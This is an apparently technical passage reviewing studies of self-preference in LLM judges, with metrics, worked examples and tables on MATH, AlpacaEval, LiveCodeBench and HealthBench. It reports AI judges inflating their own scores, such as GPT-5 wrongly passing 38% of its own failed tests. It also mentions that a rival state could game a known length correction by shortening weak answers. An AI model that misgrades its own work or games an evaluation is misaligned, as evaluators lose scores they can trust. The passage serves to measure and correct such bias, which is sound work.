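This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style by having judges grade selections from a fixed list of story elements. They found no blind self-preference after controlling for quality and excluding two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores of a seven-point scale. This doesn't prove that style causes self-preference in ordinary answers, because grading a selection differs from grading an essay in many other ways.

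Two rival states could run much of this check before a sealed evaluation. Rewriting tests work on public questions, so both sides could inspect every pair and agree that only the style had changed. The questions would have to resemble those in the real evaluation, because the preference for markdown varied so much by subject, and the test answers would have to be in the same language as the real ones. The length regression could run inside the sealed system, since it needs only verdicts and lengths, not the text. But each state would know the formula in advance and could exploit it by shortening its model's weak answers.

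## Separating self-preference from better answers

A judge that chooses its own answers may be right to do so. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, compare its own solutions to mathematics problems with those of other models. It chose its own solution over one from the small Mistral-7B 86% of the time, but over one from GPT-4o only 16% of the time. The judge was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the opponents.

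Direct scoring has the same problem. Chae and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections of story elements 1.09 points higher than other models' selections on a seven-point scale. Nearly every other judge also placed Kimi's selections among the best, so favouritism may not explain the gap. Grok 4.3 scored its own selections 0.67 points lower than other models'.

Zheng and colleagues could not tell favouritism from merit. Later researchers mostly left the answers as they were and improved the calculation.

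### Four measures and one worked example

Suppose a judge and an opponent each answer 100 questions that a program can grade. Only the judge's answer is correct on 70 questions, and only the opponent's is correct on the other 30. The judge then compares each pair of answers, with no labels showing who wrote them. It votes for its own answer on 63 of the 70 questions it got right and on 15 of the 30 it got wrong.

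The self-vote rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer, here 78%. It doesn't account for the quality of the answers. A perfect judge would have had a self-vote rate of 70% here, and a higher one against a weaker opponent.

Subtracting the true win rate from the self-vote rate gives the self-vote gap, which is 78% − 70%, or 8 percentage points. This allows for the average difference in quality, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a is the judge's true win rate, u the share of its wrong answers that it votes for, and d the share of its right answers that it votes for, then

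gap = (1 − a)u − a(1 − d) = 0.30 × 0.50 − 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.08.

The judge voted for 15 of its own wrong answers, half of the total, and did not vote for 7 of its own right ones. If it had not voted for 15 of its right answers, the gap would have been zero, even with the same votes for wrong answers.

The undeserved-vote rate is u, how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse. Here it is 15 out of 30, or 50%. All 15 votes are mistakes, but they may not be due to favouritism. The judge has already answered these 30 questions wrongly, so it may be unable to tell which answer is right, and might choose another model's wrong answer just as often.

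Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. For each question the judge got wrong, they find a wrong answer from a different model and show it to the judge beside the same correct answer from the opponent. Neither answer in this second comparison is the judge's own. The controlled excess is the average, over these questions, of

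s(judge's own wrong answer) − s(other model's wrong answer),

where s is the probability that the judge votes for that answer over the opponent's. If the judge in the example votes for the other model's wrong answer on 12 of the 30 questions, or 40%, the controlled excess is 10 points. Only 3 of its 15 undeserved votes are then evidence of self-preference.

| Measure | Result in the example | What it allows for | What can still look like self-preference |
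|---|---|---|---|
| Self-vote rate | 78% | Nothing | Better answers |
| Self-vote gap | 8 points | Average difference in quality | Guessing, if the judge's answers are usually worse |
| Undeserved-vote rate | 50% | Votes the judge's answer earned | Failure to spot the mistake |
| Controlled excess | 10 points | Difficulty of the question | A more convincing wrong answer |

The controlled excess covers only questions where the judge's answer is worse, so its effect on a ranking depends on the number of such questions. In the example, it adds 3 points to the judge's win rate. Against an equally strong opponent, the judge's answer would be worse on 50 questions, and an excess of 20 points would add 10 points to its win rate. A judge that otherwise made no mistakes would then report a 60–40 win when the true result was a tie.

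If a program can grade the answers, two rival states could compute all four measures inside a sealed system, since the calculation needs only the judge's votes and the program's grades. The wrong answers for the control could come from public models that belong to neither state.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Chen, Wei and colleagues used three kinds of task that a program can grade: 500 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the general knowledge test MMLU, and short Python programming problems with tests. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, each compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents, judging each pair of answers in both orders.

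Models that solved more of the tasks were also better judges of them. The correlation between task accuracy and judging accuracy was 0.80 on mathematics, 0.71 on general knowledge and 0.90 on programming. When the strong judges voted for their own answers, those answers were mostly correct. In cases where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B's votes for its own answer were right 97% of the time on mathematics, 84% on general knowledge and 85% on programming.

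The undeserved-vote rates look much worse. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer to a correct one 86% of the time on mathematics, 73% on general knowledge and 63% on programming, while the small Llama 3.2 3B did so 33%, 30% and 44% of the time on the same subjects. Chen, Wei and colleagues concluded that stronger models make fewer errors but are more likely to prefer their own answer when it is wrong.

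Both sets of figures can be true because Qwen2.5-72B was seldom wrong, but this also makes the 86% less reliable. That figure is an unweighted average over seven opponents. The rate was 100% against five of them, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. The five include very small models that rarely beat Qwen on a mathematics problem, so some of those 100% figures must be based on only a few questions.

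The size trend also has a possible explanation that doesn't depend on who wrote the answers. When a strong model gets a problem wrong, the problem is probably unusually hard, and the mistake may be hard to see. If the model works through the problem again while judging, it may well make the same mistake and reject the correct answer, even if another model wrote the wrong one. The undeserved-vote rate cannot distinguish this repeated error from self-preference.

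### Open-ended tasks

No program can calculate the true win rate for an essay or a translation. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the reference and calculated the self-vote gap from it. They sampled 500 questions each from AlpacaEval, TruthfulQA (which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods) and a set of German-to-English translations.

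Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B, while Llama, judging the same answers, gave Qwen 50.0%. Without a reference, this gap would look like slight self-preference by one judge or both. But the reference panel gave Qwen 54.5%, so Qwen had slightly underrated itself.

Chen, Wang and colleagues model the judge's choice as

P(judge picks its own answer) = σ(δ + b),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, δ is the true difference in quality, and b is the judge's bias towards its own answer. The self-vote gap is then the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ). The same bias produces a smaller gap when the answers differ more in quality. With b = 0.5, the gap is 12 points for equally good answers but only 2 points when δ = 3 and the judge's answer deserves to win 95% of the time. Gaps from different pairings are therefore not directly comparable.

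The model also assumes that, apart from its bias, the judge measures quality accurately. A judge that guesses will pick its own answer about half the time. If its answers should win only 10% of the time, guessing alone produces a gap of 40 percentage points.

This probably explains the largest gaps in the study. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a gap of 41.7 points against Llama 3.1 70B, while the 14-billion-parameter version had a gap of only 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models have less self-preference, which seems to contradict the finding on checkable tasks. Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same AlpacaEval answers. The 0.5-billion-parameter model gave its own worse answers an average probability of 49.8% and other models' worse answers almost the same, so it was close to guessing. With the control, the larger Qwen judges showed more self-preference. Against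 Llama 3.1 70B, the controlled excess was −0.2 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 3.3 at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested two ways of making the answers more alike. In one experiment, DeepSeek-V3, which no longer served on the panel, rewrote both models' answers in the same style, either attractive or humorous. The attractive style reduced the gap from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. The humorous style reduced it from 8.4 to 5.9 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.0 to 1.2 for Qwen2.5-72B.

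In the other experiment, Chen, Wang and colleagues changed the judges' post-training, the stage in which a model that has learned from general text is taught to answer questions and follow instructions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations. The gap fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points for Llama and from 2.1 to 1.1 for Qwen. The developers' own post-trained versions had gaps of 6.1 points for Llama and 7.6 for Qwen.

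Both results fit the idea that judges favour answers that resemble their own, but neither experiment used a control. If a rewrite makes the better answer easier to identify, or brings the two answers closer in quality, a weak judge's gap will shrink even if its self-preference doesn't change. The check that rewriting had preserved content was also indirect. A plot showed that the answers' numerical representations overlapped before and after the rewrite, but that doesn't establish that their quality stayed the same.

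### What remains after the control

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with their control added. Two are described above. The third, by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, studied news summaries and linked self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own writing. The fourth, by Mahbub and Feng, paraphrased answers to hide their authorship. The new tests covered nine datasets, 16 models and 37,448 pairs of answers. For each pair, the team averaged the probability that the judge gave each verdict over both orders of the answers.

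They concluded that, on average, the judges' general difficulty with hard questions accounted for 89.6% of measured self-preference, and only the remaining 10.4% exceeded the control. The results varied widely between judges and tasks. In this selection, the third column is the undeserved-vote rate, and the last column is that rate minus the rate for other models' answers.

| Judge and task | Cases | Vote for own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Controlled excess, in points |
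|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 58 | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 324 | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 20 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 50 | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval | 2,038 | 39.1% | 32.3% | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading comprehension | 2,341 | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 104 | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

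In the full results, the excess was above zero and statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and task, and zero or negative in 21. Chance alone would produce about three significant results in 54 tests at the 5% level, so it can't account for 28. But some of the significant effects are tiny, such as Llama 3.1 8B's excess of 1.0 point on programming.

An evaluator cannot use the 10.4% as a correction for every judge. The 89.6% appears to be a simple average of the percentage reductions in 50 of the 54 combinations, excluding the news summaries. A negative excess counts in that average as a reduction of more than 100%, so judges that marked themselves down offset judges that favoured themselves. For Llama 3.2 3B on general knowledge, the reduction was 167%. Capping each reduction at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. In the 28 combinations with a significant excess,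 the control removed about 75% of the undeserved-vote rate.

Roytburg and colleagues also measured the judges' uncertainty using entropy, which is highest when a judge gives both answers a probability of 50%. A judge's entropy was similar whether it was grading its own wrong answers or another model's, with a correlation of 0.85. They take this as further evidence that general uncertainty explains much of the measured bias. But it is weak evidence against self-preference, because a judge that gives its own answer 55% and another model's answer 45% has the same entropy in both cases, despite a 10-point preference for itself.

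### How far to trust the control

Some samples are very small because strong models make few mistakes. On mathematics, the number of cases per judge ranges from 20 for Qwen2.5-72B to 144 for Llama 3.2 3B. If Qwen's 20 cases are independent, the reported p-value implies that its true excess is between about 10 and 30 points. That is good evidence of a preference, but only a rough estimate of its size. Evaluators testing a strong judge need harder questions, so that it makes enough mistakes to study.

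For the open-ended tasks, the control also depends on reference verdicts from other models. Roytburg and colleagues reused the three-model panel from *Beyond the Surface* for AlpacaEval, translation and truthfulness. Pairs of panel members agreed only moderately, scoring 0.60 to 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen, Wang and colleagues had compared the panel with human annotators on 100 AlpacaEval questions. The panel gave Llama 3.1 70B a win rate of 66% over the 8B version and the humans gave it 63%, but the panel and the humans chose the same winner on only 74 questions.

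When the panel wrongly marks a judge's answer as worse, the calculation treats a correct vote for that answer as undeserved. These errors partly cancel if the panel makes them equally often for the judge's answers and the control answers, but not if it undervalues something that the judge's answers have and the controls lack. All six judge-task combinations for translation and truthfulness kept a significant excess, compared with two of 11 for mathematics. Self-preference may be stronger when quality is a matter of opinion, or the panel's errors may be inflating the excess. Human verdicts on the same answers would help to show which.

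The news summaries are the least convincing case. GPT-5 supplied the reference verdicts, after a small check against human judgments, and the judges were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, also from OpenAI. GPT-4 preferred the control summaries 70% of the time even though GPT-5 had marked all of them as worse, so the two models often disagreed about what makes a good summary. If GPT-5 favoured GPT-4's writing, it would have marked only GPT-4's poorest summaries as worse, and GPT-4 would have had good reason to rate those below the controls. So the large negative excess does not show that GPT-4 was biased against itself.

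The method also assumes that two answers that lost to the same opponent are equally bad, but one may have a small error in its last line while the other is wrong throughout. Across judges, the control models' win rates were close to the judges' own, with a correlation of 0.85. The controls were therefore about as capable as the judges on average, though their answers to any one question may still differ in quality.

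A judge may also favor its own wrong answer because it agrees with the conclusion, while the control reached a different one. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues kept only controls that reached the same wrong answer as the judge, so that only the working differed. Averaged over mathematics, general knowledge and programming, the excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, stayed near 12 for Qwen2.5-32B, and rose from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama 3.3 70B. These three judges therefore preferred their own working even when the final answer was the same.

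The result weakened when the controls came only from the two models closest to the judge in accuracy. The excess was then 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, 3.9 for Qwen2.5-32B and 2.1 for Llama 3.3 70B, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points. Only the excess for Qwen2.5-72B is about two standard errors above zero. Roytburg and colleagues describe their results as consistent across controls, but the estimates for individual judges depend on which controls are used.

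### When the control comes from the judge's own family

The control answers in the main test could come from a model in the judge's own family. If Qwen2.5-72B also favours answers by Qwen2.5-32B, using those answers as the control raises the baseline vote for another model's answers and makes the judge's excess preference for its own answers look too small. A judge that favours its whole family's answers as much as its own would show no excess against a control from that family.

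Roytburg and colleagues checked this by removing all controls from the judge's family. The average excess rose from 1.97 to 2.27 percentage points, a small increase that they consider marginal. Family preference would produce an increase. But both numbers are averages over all judges, including many with a negative excess. An effect in two or three Qwen or Llama judges could disappear in the average, and the comparison does not give separate results for each family.

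This matters for two rival states, because each is likely to enter several related models. If the control answers come from the judge's own developer, the test could miss a bias toward that developer's models. The control answers should come from outside the judge's family, and the evaluator should report the result for each judge.

### Ranking the same answer with different judges

The control holds the judge fixed and changes the author. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, instead held the answer fixed and changed the judge. Eight current models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that American doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them, in a random order. For each answer, the measure is

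average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the judge that wrote it.

A positive number means the judge that wrote an answer ranked it closer to first than the other judges did. The average was 1.22 positions out of eight (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), and it was positive for all eight judges. It was smaller for simulated doctor-patient consultations, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions. The effect appeared with and without a list of grading criteria.

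Part of the 1.22 arises because a judge that ranks its own answer higher must rank others lower. If each judge raises its own answer by m positions, the other seven fall by an average of m/7 each, and the measure comes to 8m/7. A measure of 1.22 therefore means that judges raise their own answers by about 1.07 positions.

The measure needs no reference verdict, and because every judge ranks the same text, an answer's quality alone can't raise it. But differences in judging ability can. Suppose four strong models write the four best answers and rank all eight accurately, while four weak models write the four worst and rank at random. The strong models give their own answers an average rank of 2.5, while the other judges give those answers 3.64, because the weak judges' random ranks average 4.5. The weak models give their own answers an average rank of 4.5, while the other judges give them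 5.64. Both groups therefore appear to favour their own answers by an average of 1.14 positions, although no judge is biased towards itself.

That example is extreme, since no current model from a major developer is likely to rank medical answers at random. Smaller differences in ability would explain only part of the 1.22. Differences in scoring could also explain part of it, for instance if one model both writes longer answers and gives more credit for length than the others do. The measure would understate self-preference if the outside judges favoured the answer too, which is possible because one of the seven always came from the same developer as the answer's author. Ansari and colleagues' result is the best sign that current judges still favour their own answers, but the figure mixes self-preference with these other differences.

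Chae and colleagues separated self-preference from answer quality with a regression that predicts a score from the judge's general severity, the average quality of the author's work, the particular item, and whether the judge and author are the same model. The same-model effect was +0.181 on the seven-point scale for all ten judges, but only +0.003 without the two judges whose ratings mostly fell on two adjacent scores. A judge that gives most answers similar scores rates weak candidates generously, including itself if it is one of them. This can look like self-preference in the regression, much as guessing can in the self-vote gap.

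The medical answers were written in prose, while Chae and colleagues used selections from a fixed list, which had no writing style to favour. The two results are compatible if self-preference comes mostly from style. They may also differ because the medical judges ranked eight answers together, while Chae and colleagues' judges scored one selection at a time. Judging the same answers in both formats would distinguish between these explanations.

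### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that works through a problem before voting may notice its own mistake. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested five judges with and without step-by-step reasoning, and found fewer undeserved votes with it. The lowest rates came from five models trained to produce long reasoning, which DeepSeek had built from Llama and Qwen models of similar size. For the Qwen2.5-32B judge on mathematics, the undeserved-vote rate fell from 71.0% to 56.2% with ordinary reasoning, and the corresponding DeepSeek model had a rate of 34.6%. The last comparison is less direct, because the DeepSeek model was judging its own answers and mistakes rather than Qwen's. The reductions were smaller on general knowledge.

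Fewer undeserved votes could mean less self-preference or better judging, so Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test of ordinary reasoning with their control. The table gives both studies' results on mathematics.

| Judge | Undeserved-vote rate, without → with reasoning (Chen, Wei and colleagues) | Controlled excess in points, without → with reasoning (Roytburg and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% → 22.8% | −4.7 → −7.3 |
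| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3% → 21.2% | −3.8 → 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% → 19.3% | 9.4 → 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5% → 27.0% | −2.8 → 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0% → 56.2% | 12.4 → 8.3 |

The undeserved-vote rate fell for all five judges, but the controlled excess rose for three. On mathematics, some judges may therefore have become better at rejecting wrong answers in general without improving as much at rejecting their own.

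However, mathematics is the least favourable of the three tasks. With reasoning, the excess over the control fell in 11 of the 15 combinations of judge and task and rose in four. On general knowledge it fell for all five judges, including from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama 3.3 70B and from 17.1 to 10.3 for Qwen2.5-32B. Roytburg and colleagues describe an increase in self-preference on general knowledge, but only the undeserved-vote rate rose, and it did so for four of the five judges.

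The runs with and without reasoning also used different numbers of cases. Llama 3.1 8B had 145 general knowledge cases without reasoning and 887 with it, so some of the change may come from the different questions. Roytburg and colleagues say there is limited evidence that reasoning remedies the bias, and their results support that conclusion better than the claim that reasoning makes the bias worse.

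The problem also affects models trained to reason. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared three judges built on Qwen2.5-32B, each against Llama 3.1 70B. The self-vote gap was 2.6 points for the ordinary version, 4.8 for DeepSeek's reasoning version and 0.6 for QwQ-32B, Alibaba's own reasoning model. With 500 questions, differences of this size could be chance. QwQ's small gap is also hard to interpret because the panel already gave it 92.4% of the wins, which left little room for its own votes to exceed that share. These reasoning judges date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody has yet published the controlled test for the reasoning models that developers now use as judges. An evaluator who turns reasoning on should run the control again with that setting.

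## Self-preference when answers are marked against criteria

Tests of what a model can do often come with a list of correct answers or required points, and the judge only marks whether each one is there. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference persists in this format, even though the judge never has to choose between two answers. Its size varies enormously between judges.

### Twelve judges and three benchmarks

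Pombal and colleagues used 12 models from five families, each as both judge and candidate. On two of the three benchmarks, a program gives the reference verdict. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that software can check, such as "no commas". From LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, they took 5,685 hidden tests for 177 problems and turned them into criteria, so the judge had to work out from the code whether it would pass each test. No program can check the medical criteria in HealthBench, the third benchmark, so the reference was the majority vote of five models, one from each family.

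The ratio is a judge's false-pass rate on its own answers divided by its average false-pass rate on answers from other families. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's code failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 as judge marked 128 of them (38.0%) as passed. Its average false-pass rate for other families was 1.9%, which gives a ratio of 20.15. An asterisk in the table marks a ratio whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

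| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54* | 1.16* |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.03* |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08* | 1.03 | 1.10* |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 1.17* | 0.80* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34* | 0.71* |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 | 2.21* | 0.96* |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.06* |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30* | 0.83 | 1.12* |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97* | 1.00 |
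| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15* | 1.54* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71* | 0.90* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78* | 0.93 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20.15 is far from typical. Seven of the 12 ratios on LiveCodeBench are between 1 and 2, and the median is 1.44. On HealthBench, both Llama judges were clearly stricter with their own failures than with those of unrelated models.

On IFEval, all the ratios except one are above 1, but only two are statistically significant. The benchmark is poorly suited to measuring the ratio for the strongest and weakest models. GPT-5 failed only 32 criteria and, as a judge, wrongly passed seven of those failures, so its interval is wide, from 0.48 to 2.53. Gemma 3 4B wrongly passed 95.8% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio would have been only 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own.

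The LiveCodeBench intervals are probably too narrow. Pombal and colleagues calculated them by resampling individual tests as if they were independent, but one bug can make a program fail many tests at once. With about 32 tests per problem, GPT-5's 337 failures could come from little more than ten problems. The effect is too large to dismiss, but the interval of 16.57 to 24.58 overstates the precision of the estimate.

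### Whether strong models' mistakes are just harder to see

A strong model's mistakes tend to be harder to spot, which could raise GPT-5's ratio just as it can raise the undeserved-vote rate. This fits the LiveCodeBench results, where about 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were in answers that the 12 judges graded with less than 70% accuracy, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B.

Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the answers by how accurately the judges had graded them, and recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio was 13.74 for answers graded with 50% to 60% accuracy, 14.66 in the next group and 7.36 in the one after that. Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed between 1.33 and 2.76. The result for gpt-oss-120B is less clear, because its ratio fell to 1.13 and 1.98 in the first two of these groups, and neither differs significantly from 1.

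A stricter comparison used only tests that both GPT-5 and one fairly strong opponent had failed, so that both sides of the ratio covered the same criteria. This resembles the matched control of Roytburg and colleagues. GPT-5's ratio was 5.45 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.14 against gpt-oss-120B and 12.33 against Qwen 3 235B, based on 209 to 247 shared failures. Much of the original 20.15 therefore came from comparing GPT-5 with weaker models, but a strong effect remained.

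Even this comparison can't show that GPT-5 favours its own code as such, because it may misread a problem when writing the code and then misread it the same way when judging. The cause matters to someone trying to fix the judge, but less to a competitor, who is disadvantaged either way.

### Converting the ratio into score points

A ratio of error rates doesn't show how much a score changes. Suppose two candidates each truly pass 60% of the criteria, and one of them is also the judge. The judge wrongly passes 0.3% of the other candidate's failures and 6% of its own, a ratio of 20. Each candidate fails 40% of the criteria, so these errors add 40 × 0.003 = 0.12 points to the other candidate's score and 40 × 0.06 = 2.4 points to the judge's. The reported scores are 60.12% and 62.4%, a gap of about 2.3 points.

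In general, if p is the share of criteria the judge's own answers truly pass, the extra points it gives itself are

100 × (1 − p) × (own false-pass rate − false-pass rate for unrelated models).

Applying this to the published LiveCodeBench figures changes which judges look worst.

| Judge | Tests its own code failed | False passes, own code | False passes, unrelated models | Ratio | Extra points for itself |
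|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.8% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 2.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 10.0% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 32.7% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.2% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36.3% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 7.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.3% | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 | 5.8 |

Llama 4 Maverick gave itself more than three times as many extra points as GPT-5, although the ratio between its false-pass rates was only 1.34. Its answers failed more criteria, and it was such a lenient judge that a modest relative difference between the rates was a large absolute one. But GPT-5's 2 extra points can matter more than Maverick's 7 if the leading models have similar scores, as GPT-5 and its nearest rivals may. Evaluators should publish both false-pass rates and the share of failed criteria, because the ratio alone doesn't show the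 effect on the ranking.

The formula also leaves out the opposite error, which is marking a criterion as failed when the answer meets it. A judge can favor itself by making this error less often on its own answers than on other models' answers.

### How far scores moved on HealthBench

To measure self-preference on HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues subtracted the panel's score for each candidate from the judge's score, then subtracted that judge's average difference across all candidates to remove its general leniency or strictness. By this measure, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, and Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points too high. The other ten judges' scores for themselves ranged from 2.1 points too low to 2.6 points too high.

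GPT-5's false-pass rates on HealthBench were 8.3% for its own answers and 5.4% for those of unrelated models. If all criteria carried equal weight, that difference would add less than 1 point. Most of the 4.6 points must come from something else, probably the opposite error, in which GPT-5 fails criteria that the panel passed. GPT-5 was a strict judge, and most of its disagreements with the panel were of this kind. If it made this error less often on its own answers, its relative score would rise while the ratio of its false-pass rates stayed modest.

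The panel already ranked GPT-5 first by about 8 points, so GPT-5's self-preference exaggerated its lead but didn't create it. In a closer contest, 4.6 points could decide the winner.

Gemma 3 4B's judgments had a larger effect. The panel gave Gemma 47.7 points and GPT-5 71.2. When Gemma was the judge, it raised its own relative score by 10.9 points and lowered GPT-5's by 12.5, which left the two nearly level.

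Self-preference explains only about half of the 23.4 points by which Gemma 3 4B, as judge, reduced the gap between itself and GPT-5. A judge that wrongly passes a fixed share of all failures helps weak candidates more, because they have more failures, so leniency alone shrinks the gaps between candidates. Qwen 3 4B, which is unrelated to either model and about as lenient as Gemma 3 4B, wrongly passed about 44% of other families' failures and reduced the same gap by 11.5 points.

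The same effect explains why Llama 4 Scout scored itself 2.6 points too high even though its ratio was only 0.80. It was stricter with its own failures than with other models', but it had the lowest score of all 12 candidates, so it benefited most from its leniency. An evaluator who looked only at the shift in score would have called this self-preference.

### Which criteria are most affected

To find out what makes self-preference worse, Pombal and colleagues fitted a regression to 211,872 HealthBench verdicts on criteria where the panel had ruled against the answer. The regression estimates how much each feature of a criterion multiplies the odds of an overly generous verdict when a judge grades its own answer, beyond the feature's effect when the judge grades other models' answers.

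For criteria about emergency referrals, the factor was 2.15. If a judge wrongly passed 10% of other models' failures on these criteria, this factor alone would raise the rate for its own answers to about 19%. The factor was similar for global health (2.14) and smaller for complex responses (1.51). It was largest for the communication theme, at 6.53, but the 95% interval runs from 1.13 to 37.7, so the effect is probably positive but its size is very uncertain.

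According to the paper's abstract, negative criteria are particularly susceptible to self-preference. A judge overrates an answer on these criteria when it misses a fault, such as wordiness. The estimated factor is only 1.08, which would raise a 10% error rate to slightly less than 11%. An evaluator gains little from rewriting negative criteria as positive ones, and more from checking the verdicts on emergencies and communication by hand.

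On LiveCodeBench, the overall ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of each judge's own answers to 5.32 for the longest quarter. Long programs are harder to check, so this could reflect difficulty as much as favouritism. The length of a criterion made no clear difference.

Disagreement between judges can also be a sign of self-preference. When Pombal and colleagues dropped the IFEval criteria on which the 12 judges agreed least, the remaining criteria showed less self-preference. An evaluator can measure agreement without a reference verdict, so this check works even for criteria that no program can test.

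### Why a panel can understate the bias

The HealthBench reference panel consisted of Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120B and the largest judge from each of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Every judge was therefore either on the panel or related to a model on it.

If gpt-oss-120B wrongly passes its own answer on a criterion and the other four panel members split two against two, its vote creates a majority for passing. The reference verdict is then that the criterion was met, so the false pass isn't counted as an error. The same can happen to GPT-5's false passes if gpt-oss-120B shares its biases.

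When Pombal and colleagues removed each judge's family from the panel, the ratio for gpt-oss-120B rose from 1.00 to 1.26, so the original panel had hidden all of its self-preference. GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67. The ratios for the other ten judges changed by 0.02 or less, so including a judge's family doesn't always cause a large error.

Excluding judges from the same family as the model being judged still leaves errors that models share across families. On LiveCodeBench and IFEval, Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that every candidate had failed. Passing any of these answers is a mistake, so judges that agree on which ones to pass are making the same mistakes. The largest judges from the five families agreed more than chance, scoring 0.15 on LiveCodeBench and 0.31 on IFEval, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites a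 study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025), which found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when they come from different companies. A panel can therefore agree on a wrong verdict, and adding more models of the same kind may not correct it.

### Comparing formats and reasoning settings

Rubric grading seems to reduce self-preference compared with pairwise comparison. Pombal and colleagues gave the open-weight judges the same IFEval criteria in several formats, and self-preference was significantly stronger when the judge chose between two answers. It was about the same in rubric grading as in direct scoring. Marking one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than marking the whole list together.

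The remaining errors in rubric grading were also milder. When a judge overrated its own answer against an opponent's on IFEval, 88% to 98% of the errors turned a loss into a tie, and the rest turned a loss into a win.

Criteria don't help much if the judge still ranks the answers against each other. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, removing the list of five criteria barely changed the average self-preference, which went from 1.22 to 1.26 positions. The judges also scored each answer from 0 to 5 on every criterion, and these scores often disagreed with the rankings. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 positions higher. Low scores like these don't prove that a judge is free of self-preference, because it may score all answers harshly, and this comparison doesn't adjust for that.

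More reasoning didn't reduce self-preference on IFEval. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low effort, 1.48 at medium and 1.60 at high, all with very wide intervals. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 0.98 at its default setting and between 1.55 and 1.63 at the three chosen levels of effort, while its accuracy rose from 84% to about 92%. The ratio can rise even when both false-pass rates fall, if the rate for other models' answers falls faster. So Sonnet may have become better at catching mistakes in all models' answers, but improved less on its own.

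### Marking against a secret answer list

When the correct answer is short and exact, a judge can make very few errors. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) had GPT-5 mark short exam answers against an answer key and compared 70,431 verdicts with those of a rule-based program. GPT-5 was too lenient in 0.50% of cases and too strict in 0.19%. These were the easiest cases to mark, and a program could have graded them without a judge, because the correct answers were whole numbers and the program had been able to find the candidate's final answer.

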